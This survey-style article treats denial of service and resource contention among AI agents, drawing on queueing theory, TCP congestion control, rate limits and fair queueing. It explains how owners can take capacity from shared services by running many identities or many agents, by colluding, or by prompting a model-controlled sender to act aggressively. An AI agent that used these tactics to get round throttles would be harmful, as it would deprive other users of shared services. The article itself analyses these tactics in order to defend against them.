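# Resource contention and denial of service among interacting AI agents

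## How shared services fail when demand exceeds capacity

An AI agent is a program that pursues a task by choosing and sending its own requests, usually with a language model making the choices in recent systems. Agents work mostly through services they share with other users, such as websites, programming interfaces (APIs), the servers that run language models, and public offices that accept forms online. Each service has limited capacity, and enough agents can use it all. They may do so by accident, by competing for something scarce, or because somebody wants the service to fail. Making a service unavailable by exhausting its capacity is called denial of service (DoS), or distributed denial of service (DDoS) when the load comes from many machines.

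In 1986 the internet suffered congestion collapse, a state in which a system is fully busy but completes little useful work. Network engineers have been building remedies since. Whether those remedies work for AI agents depends on how queues and throttles behave, and on how much a service's operators can learn from the requests it receives.

### Queues near full capacity

Suppose a server can complete an average of μ requests per second (its capacity) while λ requests per second arrive (the load). If λ is larger than μ, the backlog grows without limit. With a capacity of 100 and a load of 110, it grows by 10 requests every second, so after a minute a new request joins a queue of 600 and waits about six seconds.

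Less obviously, delay gets bad well before that point. In the simplest model there is one server, requests arrive independently at random, and the time each one needs varies randomly too (it follows an exponential distribution). The mean time from a request's arrival to its completion is then

T = 1/(μ − λ)

With a capacity of 100 requests a second, the average response time T is 20 milliseconds at a load of 50 requests a second, 100 milliseconds at 90, and a full second at 99. The work itself takes an average of 10 milliseconds at every load, and the rest is waiting. Raising the load by a tenth, from 90 to 99, therefore multiplies the response time by ten. Random arrivals come in clumps, and the server can clear the resulting backlog only with spare capacity, which shrinks from half of each second at a load of 50 to a hundredth at 99. Burstier arrivals make the wait even longer.

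Real servers also slow down as they fill up, which the formula doesn't account for. Yanacek's *Using load shedding to avoid overload*, an account of practice at Amazon, describes how a machine spends more of its time switching between tasks and less finishing them as it gets busier. Limiting the queue's length keeps the delay finite, but the limit has to be low to help much. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* gives the example of a server whose queue holds ten requests for every thread that processes them. If each request takes 100 milliseconds to process, one that joins the end of a full queue takes 1.1 seconds, including one second of waiting.

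### How useful work can fall while load rises

A client program stops waiting for a response after a fixed time, called the timeout, and treats the request as failed. Yanacek therefore defines throughput as all the requests sent to a server each second, and goodput as the portion that the server answers without error and soon enough for the client to use. If the median response time equals the timeout, half of the requests fail, even though the server may have done the work for all of them. Clients often resend failed requests, which adds to the load.

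Goodput can therefore fall while load rises. In another of Google's examples, a cluster of servers handles 1,000 requests a second until a neighbouring cluster fails and its traffic raises the load to 1,200. Servers then run out of memory, miss deadlines or crash, and the cluster completes far fewer than the 1,000 requests a second it handled before. Removing the extra load may not be enough to restore the service. A service that was healthy at 10,000 requests a second and began crashing at 11,000 will probably keep crashing at 9,000, because few of its servers are up at any moment. If only a tenth of them are up, the load has to fall to about 1,000 requests a second before the service can recover.

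The usual protection is load shedding, which means refusing some requests early so that the server can finish the rest in time. Ideally, goodput levels off near full capacity and stays there however much more load arrives. But Google's *Handling Overload* points out that refusing a simple memory lookup uses nearly as many resources as answering it, and that a server can become overloaded while spending most of its processor time refusing requests.

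### Throttles, refusals and backoff

Load shedding generally affects all customers alike. When one customer causes the overload, operators would rather limit that customer, so they use a throttle, or rate limit, which caps how many requests one sender may make in a given time. According to AWS, Amazon's cloud business, the most popular kind is the token bucket.

Picture a bucket that holds at most B tokens and gains r new ones per unit of time. Tokens that arrive when the bucket is full go to waste. Each request has to take one token out. If less than one token is left, the request breaks the limit, and the server can delay it, drop it, or mark it for lower priority. The fill rate r sets the long-run average and the depth B sets how large a burst can pass at once, so over any period t the sender gets at most B + rt requests through. The textbook chapter *Token Bucket Rate Limiting* has a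 worked example with a depth of 4 tokens and a fill rate of one token every 3 milliseconds. The sender transmits one packet (a small unit of network data) per millisecond, three times the permitted average:

| Arrival time (ms) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens before | 4 | 3⅓ | 2⅔ | 2 | 1⅓ | ⅔ |
| Tokens after | 3 | 2⅓ | 1⅔ | 1 | ⅓ | ⅔ |
| Within the limit? | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |

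The full bucket lets the sender send five packets faster than its allowed rate, but the sixth breaks the limit. A sender's unused allowance does not pass to other senders.

A web server that refuses a request can give the reason in an HTTP status code. Nottingham and Fielding (2012), in *Additional HTTP Status Codes*, defined code 429, "Too Many Requests", for a user who has exceeded a rate limit. Code 503, "Service Unavailable", means that the server is overloaded or down for maintenance. Either response can include a Retry-After header, which http.dev's *Retry-After* explains as the time until the limit resets for a 429, or until the service should be available again for a 503. Keranen, in *"Too Many Requests" Response Code for the Constrained Application Protocol*, makes the same distinction for a related protocol, where the equivalent of 429 means that the client's own too-frequent requests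 caused the overload.

HTTP does not force clients to obey the Retry-After header, which tells them how long to wait before trying again. In *Retry-After sent with HTTP 503 response is ignored*, a user called boozai reported to Firefox's developers that the browser ignored the header, and the report stayed open for two decades. Servers don't have to send a 429 (Too Many Requests) response either. Because each one uses resources, Nottingham and Fielding allow a server under attack to drop connections instead, but a well-behaved client then gets no indication of how long to wait.

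A client without instructions needs its own rule for when to retry. The standard rule is backoff, which means waiting longer after each failed attempt, for instance one second, then two, then four. In Google's example of what can happen without backoff, a server accepts 10,000 requests a second and receives 10,100. The 100 it refuses are retried a second later along with 10,100 new ones, so the load rises to 10,200 and the server refuses 200. A second later it refuses 300. The excess starts at one percent and keeps growing, even though the rate of new requests stays the same. The waits should also be partly random, because clients that fail at the same moment and wait for exactly the same time will collide again.

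### Crowds, bugs and attacks

Overload can come from many legitimate users at once, from faulty clients, or from a deliberate attack.

Jung, Krishnamurthy and Rabinovich (2002), in *Flash Crowds and Denial of Service Attacks*, studied the server logs of two websites that had sudden surges in traffic. One let viewers play along with a television show, and 71 percent of its 13 million requests on the day of its surge came within 100 minutes. The other carried the results of Chile's 1999 presidential election. In both cases, traffic rose because more people visited, while each visitor sent requests at a lower rate than usual.

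A faulty client can do similar damage with far fewer users. In September 2025, Cloudflare, whose network carries and filters traffic for other companies' websites, overwhelmed one of its own internal services (Cloudflare, 2025). A bug made its customer dashboard repeat the same call to the service many times whenever the page rendered. The service helped authorise requests to Cloudflare's other APIs, so many of those requests also failed, and the dashboard was disrupted for 75 minutes. When engineers restarted the service, every open dashboard tried to log in again at once, which destabilised it a second time.

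Attackers have learned to make an attack look like a surge of legitimate users. *Botz-4-Sale* (Kandula, Katabi and colleagues, 2005) describes attackers who study a site, then use thousands of hijacked machines to imitate ordinary browsing and send requests that take the server a lot of work, such as database searches. These requests differ from legitimate ones "in intent but not in content".

The right response to an overload depends on its cause. A surge of legitimate users calls for more capacity, a bug for a repair and an attack for a block. But requests reach the server without the reasons behind them. Cloudflare's engineers had trouble telling retries from new requests even though their company had written both the dashboard and the service, and this made the loop harder to find. Two months later, the team at first mistook an internal fault for a huge DDoS attack, as Prince (2025) recounts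 in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*. An oversized configuration file was crashing the company's software. The failure resembled an attack partly because good and bad versions of the file alternated, so the network kept recovering and failing again, and partly because Cloudflare's separately hosted status page went down too, by coincidence.

Traffic statistics help somewhat in telling a crowd of legitimate visitors from an attack. Jung and colleagues studied two such crowds, grouped the visitors by network, and found that 43 percent of the groups in one and 83 percent in the other had visited the site before the surge. For machines infected with the Code Red worm of 2001, the figure was at most about 14 percent. Legitimate visitors also slowed down when the server did, while the attacking machines kept their pace. This evidence comes from only two crowds and some rather crude attacks,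 and both signs seem more reliable for people using browsers than for agents. An agent newly started on a rented cloud server has no history with the site, and if it retries at fixed intervals, it keeps its pace when the server slows, as the worm did.

Some defences work without anyone having to determine whether a surge in requests is legitimate or an attack. Engineers at Airbnb, for example, protect their database from a rush on a single item by storing the answer or merging duplicate requests. This only works when many requests are for the same thing.

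### Agents, identities and principals

A throttle must count requests against an identity, such as a network address, an account, a key or some other credential. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Nottingham and Fielding let each server decide how to identify a "user", but agents, identities and principals do not always correspond one to one. A throttle that counts by API key treats a company's 500 agents as a single sender if they share one key. If it counts by account, a student who runs one agent through five accounts gets five allowances. If it counts by network address, one person's agent can use up the limit for two hundred people who share an office address.

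If a throttle limits each of N identities to q requests a second, the total load can reach N × q, so the throttle protects the service only while that product stays below capacity. The server described earlier can handle 100 requests a second. If it caps each identity at 2 requests a second, 40 identities sending at their limit produce a load of 80 requests a second and a mean delay of 50 milliseconds. With 49 identities, the load rises to 98 and the mean delay to 500 milliseconds. With 50, the server is saturated even though every identity is within its cap.

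Bursts add up in the same way. N token buckets of depth B can admit N × B requests at once, so if each of the forty identities has a bucket of depth 10, the server may suddenly receive 400 requests, which would take it four seconds to process.

If an operator sets q so low that N × q can never exceed capacity, most of the capacity sits idle whenever few identities are active. With 10,000 registered identities, each would be limited to one request every 100 seconds. In practice, operators promise more capacity than they have. Google gives the example of an internal service with 10,000 processors where the quotas of four customers, including Gmail and Android, add up to 13,000. The service's owner relies on the customers being unlikely to all reach their limits at once. That assumption is reasonable for products with separate users and usage patterns, but it looks much weaker for thousands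 of agents that run on the same model and start on the same schedule or react to the same news.

Google sets these quotas in processor time rather than in requests, because one request can need far more processing than another. Airbnb likewise counts the data a request touches and the time it takes against the sender's quota. A cap on the number of requests is a poor guide to load if senders can choose the requests that use the most resources.

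### Open ecosystems

A company can plan for demand on its internal services. Google's service owners negotiate expected usage with their customers, and because Google writes the software at both ends, it can also make clients limit their own requests. A client compares how many requests it has attempted in the last two minutes with how many the server has accepted. Once attempts reach twice the acceptances, the client starts rejecting some of its new requests before sending them.

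An ecosystem is open when anyone may join it and nobody controls all the clients, as with the public web or an API with free registration. The number of clients, N, then has no fixed limit. The operator cannot add backoff to other people's agents, and a principal who finds one allowance too small can often get more identities. This becomes a Sybil attack when one party uses those identities to pose as many separate parties.

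Two questions matter most for services in this position. The first is whether per-agent limits still work when one owner controls many agents or when agents collude. The second is which chains of failure operators have reason to expect, based on past failures in computer networks.

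## The Internet congestion collapse of 1986 and the senders that slowed down

On the early internet, too, nobody controlled all the machines that sent traffic. After a series of collapses that began in 1986, engineers rewrote the sending software so each sender slowed down when the network was full. That remedy is still in use, and in 2026 two research groups applied it to AI agents. But it works only while senders follow it, and a sender can often gain by ignoring it.

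### Nagle's warning

Computers send data over the internet in packets, which gateways (now usually called routers) pass from one link to the next. A gateway that receives packets faster than it can forward them stores the excess in memory and drops packets once the memory is full. To recover from these losses, the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP) has the receiver acknowledge data that arrives and the sender resend anything that stays unacknowledged for too long.

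In *Congestion Control in IP/TCP Internetworks*, Nagle (1984) warned that this resending could make a busy network nearly useless. Nagle worked at Ford Aerospace, whose private network had slow, crowded long-distance links. That network connected to the government's ARPANET, which had enough spare capacity to hide the problem.

A large file transfer can lengthen the queues at gateways, which delays both packets and acknowledgements. If the round trip takes longer than a sender's timeout, the sender resends packets that are still in a queue. The copies join the same queue, which lengthens the round trip and leads to more copies. Eventually the gateways run out of memory, every packet crosses the network several times, and useful throughput falls to a small fraction of normal.

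Nagle called this congestion collapse. The Ford engineers pushed their own network into it on purpose and found that the condition was stable. Adding memory to the gateways doesn't help, because longer queues hold more duplicates by the time the first packet is dropped.

A single faulty computer could do similar damage. In late 1983 a bug made one ARPANET computer resend the same packet as fast as the network would accept it. The gateway to Ford's network kept sending the computer "source quench" messages, the standard request to slow down, but the computer ignored them. Ford was effectively cut off from the ARPANET for several hours, until the computer crashed. Nagle concluded that gateways needed their own defenses, and suggested that a full gateway discard the newest packet from whichever computer had the most packets waiting.

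### The collapse at Berkeley and the repair

*Congestion Avoidance and Control* (Jacobson, 1988) describes the first of a series of congestion collapses on the internet, which happened in October 1986. Data throughput from Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory to the University of California at Berkeley, 400 yards away, fell from 32,000 bits a second to 40. At those rates, a page of 2,000 characters would have taken half a second to send before the collapse and nearly seven minutes during it.

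Jacobson and Mike Karels, who worked at the university, examined the version of TCP in Berkeley's Unix operating system. They traced much of the trouble to how programmers had implemented TCP rather than to the protocol itself. In a revised version of the paper, Jacobson and Karels (1988) wrote that software written in the "obvious" ways could respond to congestion in exactly the wrong way.

Their principle was that a connection in a steady state should send a new packet only when an old one has left the network. Senders can follow this rule by waiting for acknowledgements, which return no faster than the slowest link on the path delivers packets. A sender that transmits one packet per acknowledgement therefore matches that link's speed without needing to know it. The repairs addressed the cases where senders broke this rule.

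**The timer.** A sender has to decide how long to wait before it treats a packet as lost. The TCP specification suggested keeping a running average of the round-trip time and waiting twice that long. But as a network fills up, round trips become more variable as well as longer. At 75 percent of capacity, Jacobson expected them to vary by a factor of sixteen. Waiting twice the average could cope with loads of at most 30 percent, and above that senders would resend packets that were merely late. The new timer tracked the variation too. With A as the average round trip, D as the typical deviation from it and M as the latest measurement, the sender computes the error E = M − A and then updates:

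A ← A + E/8

D ← D + (|E| − D)/4

timeout = A + 2D

Two paths might both have an average round-trip time of 200 milliseconds, with a typical deviation of 10 milliseconds on one and 150 on the other. The old rule gave both a timeout of 400 milliseconds, while the new rule gives the first 220 and the second 500. The sender notices real losses sooner on the steady path and sends fewer needless copies on the erratic one.

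With exponential backoff, a sender that has to resend a packet more than once waits exponentially longer each time. Jacobson did not fully prove that this works, but he argued from linear systems theory that damping the senders exponentially should stabilise an unstable network.

Senders use acknowledgements to time their packets, but a new connection has not received any yet. Senders used to begin with a burst. On one common route, the burst reached the first gateway at 200 times the speed of the next link. The repair, called slow start, added a congestion window, which limits how many unacknowledged packets a sender may have in the network. The window starts at one packet and grows by one with each acknowledgement, so it doubles every round trip, from one to two, four and then eight. In one trace without slow start, a connection used only 35 percent of the capacity available to it, wasted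 the rest on resending, and sent some of the data five times. With slow start, it wasted no capacity on resending but took about two seconds to get up to speed.

Once the timer is reliable, a timeout almost always means a lost packet. On most paths, fewer than 1 percent of packets were lost to damage in transit, so a loss probably means that a gateway's queue has overflowed. Under congestion avoidance, the sender therefore treats each timeout as a signal of congestion. It records half of its current window as a safe level, cuts the window to one packet, and uses slow start to return to the safe level. After that, it increases the window by only about one packet per round trip. The sender cuts its window sharply because queues in a congested network grow exponentially, and senders must slow down at least as fast. It then increases the window slowly because a network fills much faster than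 it drains, so too large a window causes congestion that takes a long time to clear.

Jacobson tested the last repair, congestion avoidance, with four simultaneous transfers over a link that could carry 25 kilobytes a second. Without it, 4,000 of the 11,000 packets sent were retransmissions. One transfer got 8 kilobytes a second, two got 5 each, one got half a kilobyte, and the remaining 6 or so were wasted. With congestion avoidance, only 89 of 8,281 packets were retransmissions, and the transfers used the link's full capacity. Two got 8 kilobytes a second each and two got 4.5, a difference Jacobson attributed to older software at the receiving end.

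### Why the shares even out

Raising the rate by a fixed amount and cutting it by a fixed fraction is called additive increase, multiplicative decrease (AIMD). Chiu and Jain (1989), in *Analysis of the Increase and Decrease Algorithms for Congestion Avoidance*, showed that AIMD brings senders towards equal shares even without information about how many others there are or how fast they send. Each sender needs only a one-bit signal showing whether the link is overloaded.

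Suppose A sends at 80 and B at 10 on a link with a capacity of 100. Both add 1 at every step, and both halve their rate when the total reaches 100. After five steps they are at 85 and 15, so they halve for the first time. Each later cycle takes 25 steps.

| Cycle | A at the limit | B at the limit | Difference | A after halving | B after halving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85 | 15 | 70 | 42.5 | 7.5 |
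| 2 | 67.5 | 32.5 | 35 | 33.8 | 16.3 |
| 3 | 58.8 | 41.3 | 17.5 | 29.4 | 20.6 |
| 4 | 54.4 | 45.6 | 8.8 | 27.2 | 22.8 |
| 5 | 52.2 | 47.8 | 4.4 | 26.1 | 23.9 |

Adding the same amount to both rates leaves the difference between them unchanged, and halving both rates halves it. After ten halvings the difference is below 0.1.

Other combinations don't even out the two rates. If both senders subtract a fixed amount when the link is full, the difference between their rates stays at 70. If both multiply their rates to increase them as well as to decrease them, A's rate stays eight times B's. Chiu and Jain proved the general result for linear rules. If senders have only the one-bit signal, the decrease has to be purely multiplicative and the increase has to include a fixed amount.

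The proof assumes that all senders share one bottleneck, receive the same signal and react at the same moment, which isn't true of real senders. A sender with a short round trip adds its extra packet more often. A TCP connection's throughput is roughly inversely proportional to its round-trip time, so a sender with a 20-millisecond round trip gets about five times as much as one with a 100-millisecond round trip. The proof also assumes that users cooperate. Jacobson was more cautious, and wrote that algorithms at the endpoints could keep the load within capacity but could not ensure fair sharing, because all the traffic is visible only at the gateways.

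### Senders that don't slow down

If one sender ignores the congestion signal while the others back off, it takes the capacity they free. Floyd and Fall (1999), in *Promoting the Use of End-to-End Congestion Control in the Internet*, simulated this with three TCP connections and one sender that transmitted at a constant rate regardless of congestion. As that sender's rate rose, it took a matching share of the link and effectively shut out the other three.

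A user can also take more than an equal share without breaking the rules by opening several connections, because AIMD evens out shares among connections rather than users. A client with nine connections against a neighbour's one gets about 90 percent of the link. It also loses less speed when a packet is dropped, since only one of its nine connections halves its rate, which cuts the client's total by less than 6 percent. Floyd and Fall proposed that routers detect rule-breaking flows by comparing each flow's rate with the fastest a compliant TCP connection could reach. That maximum falls with the square root of the loss rate, so four times the loss rate halves it. They acknowledged that this test applies only to single connections, so it doesn't catch a client with nine compliant ones.

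Receivers can cheat as well, although they don't control the sending rate directly. In *TCP Congestion Control with a Misbehaving Receiver*, Savage, Cardwell and colleagues (1999) demonstrated simple attacks that let a receiver make a standard sender transmit as fast as the receiver likes. If each acknowledgement enlarges the sender's window, a receiver can speed up the sender by acknowledging one packet in several pieces, or by acknowledging data that hasn't arrived yet. The weakness was in the TCP specification rather than in programming errors, and Savage and colleagues showed how to change the protocol to remove it.

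Slowing down may not be in a sender's own interest. Suppose two senders share the link of 100. If both comply, each gets about 50. If one insists on 90 while the other complies, the selfish sender gets about 90 and the compliant one gets the remaining 10. Floyd and Fall drew on Robert Axelrod's *The Evolution of Cooperation*, which examines when cooperation can last among self-interested parties. Internet users know nothing about the others they compete with, so they can't reward or punish each other. Floyd and Fall concluded that the incentive to slow down would have to come from the network itself.

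Selfish senders with good timers can keep a single link fully productive while they starve everyone else, so they needn't suffer a collapse themselves. Jacobson calculated that if the old senders in the four-transfer test had resent only the packets that were actually dropped, they would have used the full link between them, and their behaviour would have been "anti-social but not self-destructive".

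Longer paths are more dangerous because a packet can use capacity on one link and then be dropped at the next. Floyd and Fall simulated three constant-rate senders whose traffic crossed a shared link and then a second link with 9 percent of its capacity. Most of their packets crossed the shared link only to be dropped at the second. At high load, useful traffic on the shared link fell to 10 percent of the maximum. Fair queueing, in which routers serve each flow in turn, raised this only to 35 percent. Adding more small unresponsive flows reduced useful traffic further, with or without fair queueing. Limiting each flow to an equal share therefore doesn't prevent collapse if enough flows keep sending packets that never arrive. Per-agent limits may fail in the same way on services where one owner can start many agents.

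### Why most senders complied anyway

In slides on their work, Savage and colleagues explained that not everyone cheated because cheating takes both motive and opportunity. A web server's operator could send too fast but has a commercial interest in serving all its visitors. Someone browsing the web wants faster downloads but seemed to have no way to get them before the receiver attacks were known.

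Senders slowed down largely because their default software did so automatically. Jacobson and Karels put their changes into Berkeley's widely used TCP, and users got them without making any decision about congestion. According to Floyd and Fall, every conforming TCP implementation since 1988 had kept to the two main limits, halving the window after a loss and increasing it by at most one packet per round trip. They expected these implementations to remain in use, but did not think the internet could rely on that, since the internet was "no longer a small, closely knit user community". *Multicast Congestion Control with Distrusted Receivers* adds that open-source operating systems let users alter the rules.

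The defaults have held up better than these warnings suggested. TCP remains the dominant protocol for moving data, according to *Unjamming the Information Superhighway and saving the Internet*, a history by ESnet, the US Department of Energy's research network. The defaults may not be the only reason, however. McCullough, Raghavan and Snoeren, in *The Role of End-to-End Congestion Control in Networks with Fairness-Enforcing Routers*, describe network operators increasingly using fair queueing to restrain greedy senders.

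This protection partly covers agents, because their requests usually travel over TCP. But TCP regulates packets, and the services that agents use tend to run out of other resources, such as database time, processor time on a model server, or the allowance on an API key. A request that fits in one packet can start a minute of work. TCP also does not stop a program from repeating a request. The talk *On the Evolution of End-to-end Congestion Control in the Internet* compared web users who press "Reload" to the needless retransmissions of the 1980s, and agents can repeat requests much faster than those users.

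For these resources, agent software seems to have no common default. *HIVEMIND* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026) compared Claude Code, a coding agent, with four popular frameworks for building agents (LangChain, CrewAI, AutoGen and Semantic Kernel). None of the five limited the number of simultaneous requests or slowed down in response to congestion, and only LangChain and Semantic Kernel had even partial support for tracking rate limits. The comparison comes from a paper that presents a tool to fill this gap. Developers can also add retry libraries with backoff, but each developer makes that choice separately. The developer who picks the retry rule also wants the agent's task to finish quickly, so the same person has both the motive and the opportunity that Savage and colleagues found in separate parties.

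### AIMD for groups of agents

The developers of HiveMind, the tool in that paper, built it in response to a failure on April 15, 2026, when they ran 11 Claude Code agents at once through a single API key. Three agents crashed after connection resets or a server error, each having used about 45,000 tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes). The developers believe all 11 would have finished if started five seconds apart.

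HiveMind is a program that sits between a user's agents and the model provider and limits how many requests can be in progress at once. While responses arrive within a target time, it regularly raises the limit by 0.5. When responses become slow, or the provider returns an error such as 429 (Too Many Requests), it halves the limit. It also resends failed requests with randomized exponential backoff. If at least half of the recent requests have failed, it stops sending for ten seconds and then tries a single request.

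The developers tested HiveMind on a simulated API in seven scenarios. In the scenario with five agents, none failed with or without HiveMind. In the other six, which had 10 to 50 agents, between 73 and 100 percent of agents failed without it and between 0 and 18 percent failed with it. However, the simulated agents gave up at their first unrecoverable error, so the comparison is with agents that have almost no error handling of their own. Two tests on real model servers running locally produced no failures with or without HiveMind.

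It is also doubtful that AIMD caused the improvement. When the developers reran the 11-agent scenario with parts of HiveMind switched off, seven agents failed without central retries and one failed without AIMD. None failed with everything switched on. But in the main results for the same scenario, two of the 11 agents (18 percent) failed with the complete system, so a difference of one agent is smaller than the variation between runs.

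*CONCUR* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026) makes a stronger case for AIMD, using a resource that does collapse. A model server caches its intermediate results in the memory of its graphics processors (GPUs) so that it doesn't have to process an agent's whole history again at every step. The histories grow as the agents work. When an agent pauses to use a tool, its part of the cache looks idle, and the server deletes it to make room for others. When the agent resumes, the server has to recompute what it deleted, which pushes out another paused agent's results. In one run with the DeepSeek-V3 model, the cache was 80 to 100 percent full most of the time, but it held what few requests needed. Recomputation took 49 percent of the total time. As in 1986, the system was busy repeating work, and adding agents reduced its output.

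CONCUR treats the number of active agents as the congestion window, a deletion from the cache as a lost packet, and recomputation as a retransmission. It adds two agents when less than 20 percent of the cache is in use. It halves the number of agents when more than 50 percent is in use and fewer than 20 percent of lookups succeed. Otherwise, it leaves the number unchanged. Agents over the limit pause between steps and keep their place.

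With 256 agents running on the Qwen3-32B model and eight GPUs, this cut the time to finish the whole batch from 1,480 seconds to 362, a speedup of 4.09 times. With a fixed cap on requests instead of agents, the batch took 2,049 seconds, longer than with no control, because the cap held up agents until the server had deleted their results. The speedup on DeepSeek-V3 was smaller, between 1.2 and 1.9 times.

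The method is sensitive to its settings. With the lower threshold at 10 percent of the cache instead of 20, the same Qwen batch took 2,894 seconds, almost twice as long as with no control. At 30 percent it took 779 seconds. Chiu and Jain had warned against rules that depend on the particulars of a system, since somebody has to configure them. TCP largely avoids this problem by using lost packets as its signal. CONCUR used one set of thresholds for all its main experiments, so they may carry over to other systems, but a bad choice can make a batch much slower.

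Both systems assume a single operator. CONCUR puts one controller in front of one model server, and HiveMind manages one user's agents on one machine. Neither has competing senders that need to converge, so Chiu and Jain's result about equal shares is not relevant. The operator also benefits from slowing its own agents, because its batch finishes sooner. AIMD is therefore useful to a company with a large fleet of agents, but these systems do not show whether two such companies would slow down for each other.

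### Language models as congestion controllers

Qin, Wang and Shangguan (2026), in *CCA Reimagined*, come closer to that question, although they used an ordinary simulated network. They had the language model GPT-4o-mini set each sender's congestion window. At intervals the model received recent figures for the window, round-trip time, throughput and retransmissions, and replied with a new window.

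When three senders all used the model, their throughput was uneven at first but became nearly identical within the two-minute simulation. This result was partly requested, since the model's instructions included restraining its growth so as not to crowd out other flows.

Then one of the three senders switched to BBR, a conventional algorithm that estimates the capacity of the path and probes for more. BBR got the largest share of bandwidth on every network tested. On one with rapidly changing capacity, it took 66 percent and left the two model-controlled senders with 22 and 11 percent. Their round trips lengthened and their throughput fell, as also happens when a link loses capacity. The model could not distinguish competition from lost capacity, so it reduced their sending rates, and BBR took the bandwidth they gave up.

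Since many agents run on a few models, a cautious behavior learned in training might serve as the shared default that agent software lacks. Qin and colleagues report a possible example from an earlier version of their system, in which the model always cut the window by exactly half when reducing it. They attribute this to textbooks and classical algorithms in its training data, but the prompt they published for that version limits cuts to 50 percent, which could explain the halving just as well.

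Instructions can override such a habit. When Qin and colleagues told the model to raise its window sharply if other senders seemed to be suppressing it, BBR's share on the same network fell from 66 to 50 percent, and the average round-trip time increased by less than a millisecond. An owner whose agents kept losing out to more aggressive ones could make the same change by editing a few lines of text.

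## Fair queueing, from routers to servers that run language models

An aggressive sender gains only if the service gives more to whoever sends more, as a first-come-first-served queue does. Fair queueing removes that reward by keeping a separate queue for each user and serving the queues in turn. The service sets the shares itself, so it doesn't have to trust senders to slow down.

### One queue per sender

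*On Packet Switches With Infinite Storage* (Nagle, 1985) proposed fair queueing a year after the warning about congestion collapse. Nagle compared a first-come-first-served network to the tragedy of the commons, since each computer gains by sending more but all of them lose if everyone does. Voluntary restraint tends to break down as the number of participants grows, and an authority would struggle to define good behaviour precisely enough to enforce it. Nagle therefore proposed changing the rules so that each computer's best strategy also suited the network.

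The switch takes one packet from each non-empty queue in turn, so a computer that floods it only makes its own queue longer. A computer now does best by keeping exactly one packet waiting, because it then never misses a turn and its packets get through with the least delay.

In *Analysis and Simulation of a Fair Queueing Algorithm*, Demers, Keshav and Shenker (1989) found that this scheme favors senders with larger packets, because it counts packets rather than bytes. A sender with 1,000-byte packets gets five times the bandwidth of one with 200-byte packets. Their version divides bandwidth instead, using a standard called max-min fairness.

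An allocation is max-min fair if nobody gets more than they ask for, and nobody who wants more could get it without taking from someone whose share is the same size or smaller. Suppose a service has a capacity of 10 units and its three users want 2, 4 and 10. An equal split would give each user 3⅓, but the first wants only 2. That leaves 8 for the other two, so the shares are 2, 4 and 4. The third user would still get 4 if they asked for 1,000. A fixed cap of 3⅓ per user would leave 1⅓ units idle even though two users wanted more.

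### The finish-time rule

Ideally, the link would send one bit from each busy queue in turn. With N busy queues, each would get 1/N of the link's capacity at every moment, whatever the size of its packets. Real links have to send whole packets, so the method designed by Demers and colleagues calculates when each packet would finish under bit-by-bit service and sends the packets in that order.

Let R(t) be the number of bit-by-bit rounds completed by time t. When packet i of a conversation arrives at time tᵢ with a length of Pᵢ bits, the gateway gives it a start number S and a finish number F:

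Sᵢ = max(Fᵢ₋₁, R(tᵢ))

Fᵢ = Sᵢ + Pᵢ

Whenever the link becomes free, the gateway sends the waiting packet with the smallest finish number. If two conversations start at round 0, the 1,000-bit packets of one get finish numbers of 1,000, 2,000 and so on, while the 200-bit packets of the other get 200, 400, 600 and so on. The gateway sends about five short packets for every long one, so both conversations send the same amount of data. The "max" in the first formula stops an idle conversation from saving up credit, because the finish number of its next packet is counted from the current round.

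Fair queueing guarantees that a conversation never falls more than one maximum-size packet behind what bit-by-bit service would have given it. On many networks that is about 1,500 bytes, no matter how long the conversation lasts or how much anyone else sends. But the guarantee is relative to a 1/N share of the link's capacity, where N is the number of busy queues, so it doesn't ensure a fixed rate.

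### One owner with many queues

If n honest users each keep one queue busy and one principal uses k identities to keep k queues busy, that principal gets k/(n + k) of the capacity. When n is nine, the principal gets 10% of the capacity with one identity, 50% with nine, and 91% with 91, which leaves each honest user with 1%.

Light users lose their protection as well. In the example with demands of 2, 4 and 10, suppose the third user splits the demand for 10 evenly across ten queues. There are now twelve queues, and an equal share is 0.83, which is less than the demand in any queue. The third user's total rises from 4 to 8.3, while the first user, whose demand was fully met before, drops from 2 to 0.83.

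Nagle knew that a malicious computer could get a larger share by using many source addresses, but he set the problem aside as a network security issue that was unlikely to arise by accident. An owner of AI agents can easily cause it unintentionally, since they may have ordinary reasons to start 91 agents with separate keys.

Demers and colleagues admitted that "it is not clear what constitutes a user". Giving each source an equal share penalises file servers, which legitimately send a lot. Giving each receiver a share lets anyone use up that share by sending the receiver junk. Giving each process a share encourages people to start more processes. Demers and colleagues settled on a share for each pair of source and destination, although a malicious source could still crowd out others by sending packets to many destinations. Giving each agent a queue is most like giving each process one, and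 it likewise encourages people to start more agents.

### To whom should shares be fair?

Briscoe (2007), in *Flow Rate Fairness*, argued that equal rates for flows were the wrong goal for both TCP and fair queueing. A flow is a transfer of data between two programs, and Briscoe, who worked at the telecoms company BT, thought that capacity should be divided fairly among people and organisations instead. Briscoe compared equal flow rates to calling food rations fair "because the boxes are all the same size", however many boxes each person got. Users could gain by opening extra connections or keeping them going for longer, and file-sharing programs already did both.

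Users could also collude. Suppose three pairs of computers share a link and relay parts of each other's traffic, so that their three flows become nine, one from each sender to each receiver. A fourth pair that doesn't collude then gets a tenth of the link, while each colluding pair gets three tenths. A limit of one flow per source and destination wouldn't stop them, because each of the nine flows has a different combination of source and destination.

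Briscoe wanted to measure the congestion that each user imposes on others, an idea from Frank Kelly's 1997 work. The measure is congestion volume, the amount of data a user sends multiplied by the fraction the network has to drop or mark because of congestion. If two users send 200 and 300 kilobits a second into a link that carries 450, a tenth of the traffic is excess. Over half a second, the first user causes 10 kilobits of congestion volume and the second causes 15. If the second user splits the traffic into ten flows, the ten together still cause 15. When the link has room to spare, the congestion volume is zero.

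An internet provider could then give each customer a monthly allowance of congestion volume for a flat fee. Routers wouldn't need to identify the owner of each flow, because the provider would add up the congestion volume at the customer's own connection. However, existing protocols didn't show congestion at that point, and re-ECN, the change Briscoe proposed to fix this, still had a known vulnerability.

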